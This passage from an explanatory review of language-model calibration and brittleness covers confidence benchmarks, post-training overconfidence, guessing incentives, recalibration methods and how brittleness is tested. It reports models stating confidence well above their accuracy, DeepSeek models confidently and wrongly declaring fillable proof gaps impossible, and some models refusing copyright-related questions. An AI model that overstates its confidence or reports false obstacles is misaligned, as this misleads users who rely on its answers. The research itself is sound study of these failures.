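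Averaged over all 11 models, the models were overconfident at the 1-year radius, where confidence was 34.2% and the actual probability was 9.6%. They were underconfident at the 20-year radius, where confidence was 80.5% and the actual probability was 92.0%. Rounding can't explain these gaps. Most stated confidences were multiples of 5%, including 91.4% of those from chat models, but rounding to the nearest 5% changes a number by at most 2.5 percentage points.

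The correlation between stated confidence and the actual probability averaged 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models. The chat group also contained older and smaller models, so this difference doesn't establish that training a model to reason improves its calibration. The life tables may also have been in the models' training data. Michael and colleagues argue that this should have raised both accuracy and confidence, so it wouldn't explain a gap between the two. Every LifeEval question has the same form, so good calibration on it might not carry over to other tasks.

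### Private questions and a human tester

*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) is a benchmark of 200 newly written four-option questions, kept private so that no model could have learned the answers in training. Fifty are about physical situations, such as where a marble ends up when someone turns over a mug with a hole in it. Fifty are calculations in which one slip leads to a plausible wrong option, and fifty ask for a specific word from a well-known book. The last fifty are practically unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. The model answers each question and gives a probability from 0 to 100, with 25 defined in the prompt as a random guess.

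The test covered 15 systems, three of which were GPT-5 at different levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it answers. Each answered all the questions three times. A volunteer also took the test, with internet access and one minute per question. The main measure was the Brier score, and the table adds the score that a constant forecast equal to each system's accuracy would have earned:

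| System | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human tester | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5, standard effort | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
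| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.188 | 0.227 | 0.239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Two models had a better Brier score than the volunteer, but only by 0.002, which is less than the run-to-run standard deviations of their scores (0.006 and 0.012). The volunteer had the lowest ECE. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate system, which helped its Brier score. Compared with a constant forecast, the volunteer's stated confidences lowered the Brier score by 50%, Claude Opus 4.6's by 44% and Gemini's by 28%. On this test, the volunteer seems to have been slightly better than either model at giving lower confidence to wrong answers, though one volunteer can't represent people in general.

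The last five systems in the table scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score for picking options at random and always stating 25% confidence. ffrench-Constant and colleagues treat this as a sign of poor calibration, but the comparison is harsher than it looks because the Brier score also depends on accuracy. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored somewhat better than they would have by always stating their own overall accuracy as their confidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about the same as it would have that way, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly worse. Only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored much worse. Nearly all its confidences were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%, and they had little relation to whether its answers were right.

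Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question. On the unknowable ones, the stronger models usually gave 25% confidence but were right considerably more often, perhaps because some of the listed options were more plausible than others. The volunteer got 28% of these questions right. Some OpenAI and Google models often refused to reproduce words from copyrighted books, which complicates their results. The researchers scored each refusal as a random answer given at 25% confidence. GPT-5 Nano, a small version of GPT-5, refused 18.7% of the time, so its score partly reflects a policy on copyright.

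### Confidence in a proof

A model can score points on multiple-choice questions by guessing. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, May 2026) tests models on formal proofs, where guessing rarely works. In one task, a model receives a list of equations and a proof that turns one expression into another by replacing equals with equals. Some consecutive steps are missing, on average about 12 of 19. The model has to supply steps that fill the gap, or say that no such steps exist, and rate its confidence from 1 to 5. A program checks the result. Of the 200 gaps, 193 can be filled.

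To compute calibration, Arkoudas and Batzoglou treated the five confidence levels as probabilities of 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95%. They concluded that none of the 24 models was well calibrated. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE), 0.12, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 with 0.13, and all the others were above 0.2. Grok-3, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral's Magistral were typically off by 70 to 90 percentage points. They filled at most 4% of the gaps correctly, so almost any confidence would have been too high.

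But difficulty alone doesn't explain the differences. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved almost the same share of the problems, 41% and 40%, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's ECE was above 0.4, more than three times that of Claude Opus 4.5. Gemini 3 Pro was the second most accurate model, at 62%, and had an ECE of 0.27.

For most models the largest errors came at levels 4 and 5, where a user would be most inclined to accept an answer unchecked. Arkoudas and Batzoglou illustrate the consequences with a bet. Someone who trusts a stated confidence of 95% should be willing to risk $19 to win $1. If only 70% of such answers are right, the bettor loses $5 per answer on average.

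GPT-5.2 was the main exception. At level 5, its success rate differed from 95% by only 0.008. This must be partly luck, because even a perfectly calibrated model that gave all 200 answers at this level would miss by about 0.01 on average. The close match also depends on treating level 5 as 95% confidence. The prompt described it as perfect confidence, and if that means 100%, the error would be about 0.05. Still, GPT-5.2 was right about 19 times in 20 when it chose the top level, which is accurate enough to be useful. Its lower levels were much less reliable, with errors as large as 0.5.

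A model's stated confidence isn't necessarily low when it answers that a gap in a proof can't be filled, even though the answer looks cautious. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 gave this answer for more than 150 of the 193 gaps that can be filled, with a median confidence of 4. Their explanations often cited the problem's complexity as the reason they had stopped. A user who accepted these answers would have had apparently good reason to conclude that most of the proofs couldn't be repaired.

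### Tests from autumn 2026

Two papers from autumn 2026 tested newer models and still found overconfidence. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) audited how models from six developers answer questions as agents, both with clean evidence and with buried evidence. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave nearly all its answers at 90% confidence or above. With clean evidence, it gave 123 answers in this range, with a mean confidence of 98.5%. That implies about 2 errors, but the model made 21. The figures were similar with buried evidence, at 98.4% confidence and 81.4% accuracy. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated with clean evidence and mildly overconfident with buried evidence. It also used more levels of confidence, which gives users more information for judging its answers.

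*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) tested eight models on MMMU-Pro, a set of questions that combine text and images across many academic subjects. All eight were overconfident on average. Claude Sonnet 5 was the best calibrated, with a gap of 10.1 points between confidence and accuracy and an ECE of 0.108. The largest gap was 59.6 points. Several models were also strongly overconfident on MMLU-Pro, a text-only set of graduate-level questions, where Claude Sonnet 5 was again the best calibrated.

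More confident answers were generally more accurate on both sets, so the paper proposes using confidence only to sort them. An auditor groups the answers by stated confidence, has people check a sample from each group, and estimates overall accuracy from the results. The conjecture forecasts that Khaitan and colleagues studied were likewise too high but somewhat useful for ranking.

These results are consistent with the hard-easy effect. In the trivia test by Meyer and colleagues, DeepSeek Flash answered about 90% of questions correctly and was well calibrated. On MMMU-Pro, where every model was overconfident, none exceeded 63.5% accuracy. The two tests also used different models and prompts, so we can't tell how much of the difference in calibration is due to difficulty. Still, a model that is well calibrated on trivia may not be well calibrated on specialist work.

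### What developers publish

Most companies that build the models publish little about calibration, though they easily could. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) reviewed the technical report or model card for one release from each of nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3. All gave results on dozens of capability and safety tests, but none gave a measure of calibration. OpenAI's GPT-4 report had shown how calibration changed with training on human ratings, but reports on later models left it out. The review was an illustration, not a complete survey, and by its own account may have missed isolated cases. Several of the releases it covered have since had successors.

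Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue that the omission is a matter of convention. Standard tests already mark each answer right or wrong, and a developer can get a confidence by asking the model for one. Calibration is harder to measure in open-ended writing, because "right" has no clear meaning when many replies may be acceptable, but most of the tests in these reports use multiple-choice questions, short answers, mathematics or code.

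### How often models guess

For the newest models, a figure that is easy to find and easy to mistake for calibration is the "hallucination rate" from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models independently. It comes from a test of factual knowledge that Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. A model may decline to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the version in use since October 2026, defines the rate as follows:

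hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly answered + declined)

The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not answer correctly. According to Artificial Analysis, it is 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, both at high reasoning effort. In articles from late October and November 2026, the firm reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, both at maximum effort.

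A rate of 50% doesn't mean that half of a model's answers are wrong. The firm also publishes a net score, which rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and treats refusals as neutral. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, we can combine it with the rate to estimate how often each outcome occurred. On that basis, Claude Opus 5.5 had a net score of 48 and was right on about 65% of the questions and wrong on about 17%. Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54 and was right on about 59% and wrong on about 5%. Among the questions each model tried to answer in full, about one answer in five was wrong for Claude and one in fourteen for Gemini, so Claude's answers needed more checking even though it got more questions right.

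Jackson and colleagues describe their test as a measure of "knowledge calibration". Declining is certainly a signal of doubt, but the hallucination rate measures willingness to guess, since the test doesn't ask how confident the model is in the answers it gives. Imagine a perfectly calibrated model with 100 questions. Its confidence is 90% on 50 of them, 60% on 30 and 10% on 20. The rate depends entirely on when it chooses to answer:

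| Answers when confidence is | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | 45 | 5 | 50 | 9% | 40 |
| At least 60% | 63 | 17 | 20 | 46% | 46 |
| Any level | 65 | 35 | 0 | 100% | 30 |

The model is equally well calibrated in all three rows, yet the rule with the best net score has a hallucination rate of 46%. A model that followed the first rule but stated 99% confidence in every answer would be overconfident by 9 percentage points, and its hallucination rate would still be 9%.

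A model can also achieve a very low rate by declining almost everything it doesn't know, however little it knows. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest rate in Artificial Analysis's rankings, 1%, but was far from the top for accuracy. The firm therefore uses the net score as its main measure. When it launched the test, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to answer a difficult question wrongly than correctly.

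A fall in the rate is more informative when accuracy holds up, because a model that declined more often at random would lose right answers along with wrong ones. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate at maximum effort had dropped from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra without any loss of accuracy. The 51% can't be compared with the 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, because in October the firm removed questions that had become too easy, so the two models took different tests.

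## Why models are overconfident and what changes it

Pretraining penalizes overconfidence, and base models are often well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. Most of the overconfidence in chat assistants appears during post-training, but researchers disagree about which part of post-training causes it.

### Why pretraining favours calibration

A scoring rule turns a stated probability and an outcome into a penalty. The rule is proper if a forecaster can expect the lowest penalty by stating the true probability. Take an event with a 70% chance of happening and a forecaster who states a probability q. Under log loss, the penalty used in pretraining, the expected penalty is

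−0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q)

If an event has a 70% chance of happening, the expected log loss is 0.61 for a forecast of 70%, 0.69 for 50% and 0.76 for 90%. Log loss is a proper score, meaning that its expected value is best when the forecaster reports the true probability. The Brier score is also proper, but the absolute difference between forecast and outcome is not. For a forecast of q, the expected difference here is 0.7 − 0.4q, which is lowest at q = 1, so this score rewards the forecaster for claiming certainty.

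The argument that base models should be calibrated has four steps:

1. Pretraining adjusts a network to lower its average log loss on the next token.
2. Log loss is proper, so any systematic miscalibration leaves room for improvement. If tokens that get a probability of 90% come next only 70% of the time, lowering that probability to 70% reduces the loss.
3. If a correction is simple enough for the network to learn, pretraining will normally have made it already.
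4. A well-trained base model therefore has little simple miscalibration left, at least on text like its training data.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a short version of the second step. They multiply the probability of every string whose probability is above some threshold by a common factor, then rescale so that the total is 1. The rate at which the loss changes with that factor equals the miscalibration at the threshold, so a miscalibrated model could still lower its loss by adjusting the factor. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, prove the more general result that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no correction of its confidences would lower its loss. The third step is a plausible assumption, but the existing proofs cover only weaker versions of it.

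Even if every step holds, the model's probabilities match how often claims appear in text, not how often they are true. If four in five texts repeat a misconception, a calibrated model gives it a probability of 80%.

### From tokens to whole answers

The answer to a multiple-choice question is a single token, so calibrated token probabilities make the answer calibrated too. They don't guarantee this for longer answers, which can be phrased in many ways. Suppose a base model names Paris, in various phrasings, in 70% of its replies to questions of some type, but Paris is correct for only 60% of those questions. To correct this, the model has to lower the probability of every phrasing that names Paris, starting with the first token. It can do so only if it can estimate which answer it will give before it writes anything. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore predict that a base model's answers will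 be calibrated when the model can predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone.

They tested this in more than 650 experiments on models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. They drew 50 replies per question and measured confidence by how often the replies agreed. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, including models with under a billion parameters. On mathematics, models became poorly calibrated when they wrote out their reasoning. A model that works through a problem usually can't predict its answer in advance, and base models that reasoned were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but it made up too small a share of the replies.

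Log loss does not support the calibration of stated confidence in this way. It trains a base model to write "80%" where that number would have appeared in the training text, and people round and exaggerate. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) measured both kinds of confidence in six base models on MMLU. ECE was between 0.04 and 0.10 for token probabilities, and between 0.17 and 0.52 for the percentages the models gave when asked.

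### What post-training changes

OpenAI's GPT-4 report of 2023 made the best-known comparison. It plotted the model's calibration on multiple-choice questions before and after reinforcement learning. The pretrained model was well calibrated and the post-trained one was clearly worse. That was one model from one company, but Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found the same change in all six of their models, again using token probabilities:

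| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, post-trained | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained, plain prompt | ECE, post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
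| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

The post-trained models' accuracies were measured in the chat format, which marks the user's and the assistant's turns. People normally use these models in that format, so the researchers checked whether the format itself raised expected calibration error (ECE). It added about 0.03 on average, whereas post-training added 0.13.

These models had all gone through several kinds of post-training, so the table can't show which kind harmed calibration, and other experiments conflict. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) found that supervised fine-tuning on instructions significantly damaged calibration and that later training on human ratings did little further damage. Nakkiran and colleagues found nearly the opposite when they compared three related versions of Mistral 7B. The version with supervised fine-tuning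 was better calibrated than the one that had also gone through direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of preference tuning. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports experiments on Qwen3-4B, whose developers had finished its training with reinforcement learning. Further supervised fine-tuning restored good calibration, whereas further reinforcement learning narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy only by raising accuracy.

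The choice of training text may explain much of the conflict. Supervised fine-tuning still uses log loss, so it pulls the model towards the frequencies in the new training text, which helps only if that text is a fair sample. In the 2023 experiments, badly distributed synthetic data did more harm. The harm also grew with longer training and shrank when the tuning changed fewer parameters, as one would expect if the models had overfitted a narrow data set. The data in *Know When You're Wrong* included exercises in which the model judged answers.

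Reinforcement learning replaces log loss with a reward, and rewarding correctness can favour certainty. Suppose answer A has a 60% chance of being right and answer B has 40%. A model that writes A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time is rewarded on 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of its attempts. A model that always writes A is rewarded on 60%. Training therefore pushes the model towards always writing A, so A's token probability and the agreement between sampled answers both approach 100%, even though A has only a 60% chance of being right.

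Preference tuning also contributes to overconfidence. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and the reward model trained to predict their ratings learns the same preference. Tuning can therefore affect a model's wording and stated confidence as well as its token probabilities, though stated confidence may stay better calibrated. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that GPT-4's stated probabilities were much better calibrated than the probabilities with which it produced its answers.

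### The incentive to guess

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Getting three different answers is a clear sign of uncertainty, yet each reply on its own gave a definite date.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" predicts that a base model will invent birthdays, because a calibrated model spreads its probability over possible dates when it has no evidence for any of them. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there only once, the paper predicts that the model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Post-training could teach the model to say "I don't know" instead, but the paper argues that this mostly fails because of how developers grade models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examined marked answers right or wrong and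 gave no credit for abstaining. If a right answer earns 1 point and both an error and an abstention earn 0, an answer with probability p of being right earns p on average, so guessing beats abstaining whenever p is above zero.

Their proposed remedy is to deduct t/(1 − t) points for each error and to state the threshold t in the question. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

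which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its own formula gives 3.) A model with a 60% chance of being right would score 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, so it should abstain. At 80% it would score 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 and should answer.

The arithmetic is sound, but it is less clear how much of real models' behaviour it explains. Benchmark scores are not a training signal, so the incentive to guess affects models only if developers tune them to do well on benchmarks. The incentive is more direct in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which usually gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Developers can still resist it, since models tested on much the same benchmarks differ greatly in how often they guess, as their hallucination rates show.

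The argument also explains why models answer better than it explains why they are overconfident. A grader that ignores stated confidence leaves the number uncorrected, but gives a model no reason to write 95% rather than 60%. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense similarly say that calibration suffers because training optimises what developers measure. The penalty can't correct a model's estimate of its own accuracy unless it feeds back into training. Without that, a model that puts its chance of being right at 90% when it is really 60% will still answer at t = 0.75, and lose an average of 0.6 points each time.

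Kalai and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Their three outcomes (right, wrong and "I don't know") don't distinguish minor errors from serious ones, and leave out hedged answers and requests for clarification. A long biography with one false date is scored the same as one that is false throughout. The ideal penalty would depend on the harm an error does, which varies between users, so any standard threshold is partly arbitrary.

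### Confidence in a model's own answers

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also tested whether a model's confidence in an answer depends on who appears to have given it. They showed the model a question and a possible answer, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The answer appeared either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written it, or in the user's message. They measured confidence in three ways: with P(True), as a percentage, and as a phrase on a seven-step scale from "very low" to "very high".

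Models were more confident in an answer when it appeared in the assistant's turn. On MMLU, the average difference across the six open models was 15.8 percentage points for P(True), 18.1 for percentages and 26.8 for phrases. The difference varied widely between models. For percentages, it was 1.5 points in Llama 3.1 70B and 35.4 in Qwen3 30B. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed differences of 7.6, 11.2 and 22.2 points on the same three measures. On three other tests, including school mathematics and questions about common misconceptions, the averages for the open models ranged from 7.5 to 19.6 points. Sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with their users, would have produced the opposite result.

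The researchers call this an "ownership bias" and suggest that a model takes the fact that it gave an answer as evidence that the answer is good. That inference would be partly justified if the model had chosen the answer itself. But on MMLU they put each of the four options into the assistant's turn, including those the model would have rejected, so the experiment shows the effect of where an answer appears more than of who wrote it. The question's wording also changed from "the answer" to "your answer", which may account for some of the difference.

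One recommendation is to move a model's answer into the user's message before asking for its confidence. This needs no retraining, and it lowered ECE on MMLU by 0.098 to 0.261 on average. The test's design exaggerates the benefit, because only one in four of the answers tested is right. Confidence should therefore average 25%, and nearly anything that lowers it will help. The answers a model chooses are right far more often, so the same reduction could make it underconfident about them. ECE also fell on the other three tests, though, by 0.063 to 0.181 on average. The only measures were ECE, the Brier score and raw confidence, so it is unclear whether the change helps separate right answers from wrong ones.

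### What noise can explain

Some apparent overconfidence may arise without bias. Michael and colleagues favour an explanation of the hard-easy effect that psychologists have proposed for people, in which confidence is a noisy signal of the chance of being right and so only partly follows changes in difficulty.

A perfectly calibrated model can look overconfident on a test made up only of hard questions. Suppose a model sees equal numbers of hard and easy questions, and gets 50% of the hard ones and 90% of the easy ones right. It can tell which kind a question is three times in four. It will then be right on 60% of the questions that look hard to it and 80% of those that look easy. If it gives those percentages as its confidence, it is perfectly calibrated. But if a tester sorts the questions by their actual difficulty, the model's mean confidence on the hard ones is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 80%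 = 65%, which is 15 points too high. On the easy ones it is 75%, which is 15 points too low. This pattern is called the hard-easy effect, and here it appears even though the model has no bias.

A real bias would show up as a gap between mean confidence and accuracy over the whole mix of questions, since errors due to noise cancel there. On LifeEval, the reasoning models pass this check, but the chat models fail it, with overconfidence of about 14 points. This suggests bias in the chat models but doesn't prove it, because LifeEval is hard even for a perfect guesser, and a model whose confidence suits easier questions would also look overconfident there. LifeEval also states the radius in the prompt, which shows how hard the question is, so a noisy impression of difficulty can't explain confidence that doesn't change with the radius.

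Averaging several stated confidences for the same answer would remove much of the noise if it varied independently between runs. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) tried this with a 7-billion-parameter model in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. The Brier score improved only modestly because the model gave similar confidences each time, so any noise in that model was mostly a stable misjudgement of particular questions.

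### Corrections after training

The easiest remedy leaves the model unchanged and adjusts its confidences. A developer collects answers already marked right or wrong, fits a curve that converts raw confidence into a success rate, and applies the curve to new answers. Temperature scaling is the simplest version. It divides the logits by a single number T, chosen to fit the marked answers. For a single confidence c, it divides log(c/(1 − c)) by T. With T = 2, a confidence of 99% becomes 91% and 90% becomes 75%. No value of T can move a confidence from above 50% to below it. Platt scaling also adds a constant, which removes this limit, and isotonic regression allows any curve that never falls.

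The limit matters when a model is very overconfident. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) corrected the stated confidence of GPT-5-mini on several text-labelling tasks, using 1,000 marked examples for each. On the one called EmoBank-dominance, the results were:

| Confidence from GPT-5-mini | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.624 | 0.527 |
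| Temperature scaling | 0.351 | 0.251 |
| Platt scaling | 0.005 | 0.130 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.011 | 0.133 |

Always giving 50% confidence produces a Brier score of 0.25, so temperature scaling seems to have lowered nearly every confidence to 50%. If so, an ECE of 0.351 implies an accuracy of about 15%. Always giving 15% confidence would produce a Brier score of about 0.127, slightly better than Platt scaling's. After Platt scaling, the confidences were right on average but were almost no help in identifying which labels to trust.

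Correcting confidence with a rising curve can't make it better at ranking right answers above wrong ones. The answers stay in the same order, so AUROC doesn't change, and answers that had the same confidence before the correction still do afterwards. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) found that GPT-4o Mini had a raw confidence of exactly 1 on 45.7% of MMLU questions. The paper's fitted correction brought average ECE below 5% on most benchmarks, but no curve can separate the right answers from the wrong ones within that 45.7%.

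The curve is also fitted to a particular set of questions, and may correct too little on harder ones. For example, answers given with 90% confidence might be right 80% of the time on the original questions but only 50% of the time on harder ones. Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, found a similar difference in two early models, BERT and RoBERTa. Temperature scaling reduced calibration error on familiar kinds of data. On unfamiliar data, label smoothing helped instead, by training the model towards targets slightly short of certainty.

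### Training for calibration

Changing the model itself can go further. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024), for example, altered the reward in preference tuning to counter the reward's bias towards confident answers. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) started from a model with a calibration error (ECE) of 0.195 after DPO. Temperature scaling reduced the error to 0.113, and fine-tuning designed for calibration reduced it to 0.024. Training on ECE alone reduced it almost to zero, but accuracy dropped to 25%, which is possible because a model that guesses at random among four options and reports 25% confidence is perfectly calibrated.

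Damani and colleagues avoid this trap by combining a reward for correctness with a proper scoring rule. The model writes an answer and a confidence q, and earns

reward = y − (q − y)²

where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For an answer with probability p of being right, the best confidence to state is q = p, and the expected reward is then p². Since p² grows with p, the model also does best to give the answer most likely to be right. The Brier term alone would not ensure this. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would lose nothing, while an honest answer with a 60% chance would lose 0.24 on average. Log loss fails in this role because its penalty has no upper limit and can outweigh the reward for being right.

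They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the needed paragraphs so that certainty was often unjustified. They then tested stated confidence on HotpotQA and on six data sets that played no part in the training:

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Other tasks, accuracy | Other tasks, ECE | Other tasks, AUROC |
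|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, plus a separate model that rates answers | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Combined reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

After training with the ordinary reward for correctness, the model's ECE on HotpotQA was 0.37, exactly its error rate. A model that always claimed 100% confidence would have the same ECE, and its AUROC would be 0.50, as it was here. The base model's stated confidence was already much too high, so the reward didn't create the overconfidence. It reduced ECE on HotpotQA only by raising accuracy, and increased it elsewhere.

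The combined reward improved both calibration and discrimination with almost no loss of accuracy. Most of the gain came from the reward itself. Asking the ordinarily trained model to reason about its uncertainty lowered ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, whereas the model trained with the combined reward still had an ECE of 0.09 when told to skip that reasoning. Discrimination carried over almost fully to the new tasks, but calibration only partly. The model's ECE on those tasks was 0.21, which was half that of the ordinarily trained model but seven times its own ECE on HotpotQA. On unfamiliar questions, its confidences in mutually exclusive answers often added up to more than 100%.

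## What brittleness is and how it is measured

A model is brittle if a small change to its input that should not matter causes a large change in its output. A tester can measure calibration from one answer to each question, but measuring brittleness requires at least two versions of each question, a rule for deciding whether they should get the same answer, and a definition of what counts as a change in the output.

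### Changes that should not matter

The first row of this table is a multiple-choice question, and each of the other rows changes it in one way:

| Change | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | Which of these numbers is divisible by 3? (A) 10 (B) 12 | 12 |
| Typo | Which of these nubmers is divisible by 3? (A) 10 (B) 12 | 12 |
| Paraphrase | Which of these numbers is a multiple of 3? (A) 10 (B) 12 | 12 |
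| Reordered options | Which of these numbers is divisible by 3? (A) 12 (B) 10 | 12 |
| Added "not" | Which of these numbers is not divisible by 3? (A) 10 (B) 12 | 10 |
| Changed number | Which of these numbers is divisible by 5? (A) 10 (B) 12 | 10 |

The typo, the paraphrase and the new order leave 12 as the correct answer, so a model that answered 12 before should answer 12 again. When the options are reordered, the tester has to compare the numbers chosen rather than the letters. A model that always picks B gives the same letter both times, but its answer changes from 12 to 10.

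After the added "not" or the changed number, the correct answer is 10. A model that still answers 12 makes the opposite mistake from a brittle one, because it ignores a change that matters. Tests that measure only brittleness miss this failure and can give it a high score, since a model that answered 12 to everything would look perfectly stable.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested for both failures in programs that judge whether a text is positive or negative. Some tests made changes that should have no effect, such as swapping two neighbouring letters. Others made changes with a predictable effect. Adding "You are lame." to a tweet about an airline, for example, should not make its rating more positive. Microsoft's program changed its rating of only 5.6% of tweets after a letter swap, but it misjudged every test sentence of the type "I thought the plane would be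 awful, but it wasn't." These results show that a system can cope with most typos and still mishandle negation, though the program dates from 2019 and is no guide to current models.

Liang and colleagues also tested whether models respond to changes that alter the correct answer, but only on two of their tasks, because few data sets included such altered questions with their new answers.

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) count a change to a question as preserving meaning if the correct answer stays the same and the question keeps the information needed to find it. To check their riskiest changes (typos, deleted function words, and merged or split words), they had GPT-5 compare 2,400 altered questions with the originals. It found that five had lost something crucial. Splitting up "greater than", for example, can change the logic of a question, and deleting "of" or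 "to" can obscure how two quantities are related. Three experts judged a smaller sample and agreed with GPT-5 in 94% of cases.

A test of brittleness needs more than two questions with the same correct answer. "Is 7 a prime number?" and "Is 11 a prime number?" both have the answer yes, but they are different questions, and a model could answer one correctly and not the other. A change to a question can also be large and still leave the correct answer the same. Brittlebench's default settings give every word a 50% chance of a typo, so a 20-word question will have about ten misspelt words. A reader could probably still work out the answer, but few users type that badly, so a drop in accuracy on such questions is weaker evidence of brittleness than the same drop after a single typo.

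The two versions of a prompt must also ask for the same kind of reply. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires wordings to share a task, content, answer format, reasoning level and scoring method. If one version asks for an option letter and the other for a sentence, a difference in score may come from the format. Tasks such as writing an email have no answer key, so *POSIX* (Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues, 2024) uses a looser rule, under which two prompts match if they have the same underlying goal, intent or meaning.

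### Other reasons why answers change or fail

Tests of brittleness need a baseline for run-to-run variation, because some answers change even when the wording doesn't. If 4% of answers change when a tester repeats the same prompt, a change in 5% of answers after a typo is very little evidence that the typo had an effect. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) describes a similar baseline in a study of how compression affects a small model's decisions. Reruns of the uncompressed model, with the questions grouped and ordered differently, show how many decisions change without compression.

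Testing for brittleness also differs from deliberately attacking a model. The tester lists ordinary wordings in advance, and even the worst result on that list is usually much milder than what an attacker could achieve.

Failure on unfamiliar subjects is a separate problem. A model that answers questions well on English contract law but badly on Norwegian fishing law may simply not know Norwegian fishing law. The two sets of questions have different answers, so they can't be compared as two wordings of the same question. Liang and colleagues describe the robustness they measured as "local" because each altered question stays close to an original. They found unfamiliar material harder to test because the tester needs questions labelled by subject and some knowledge of what was in the training data.

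### Words, answers and average scores

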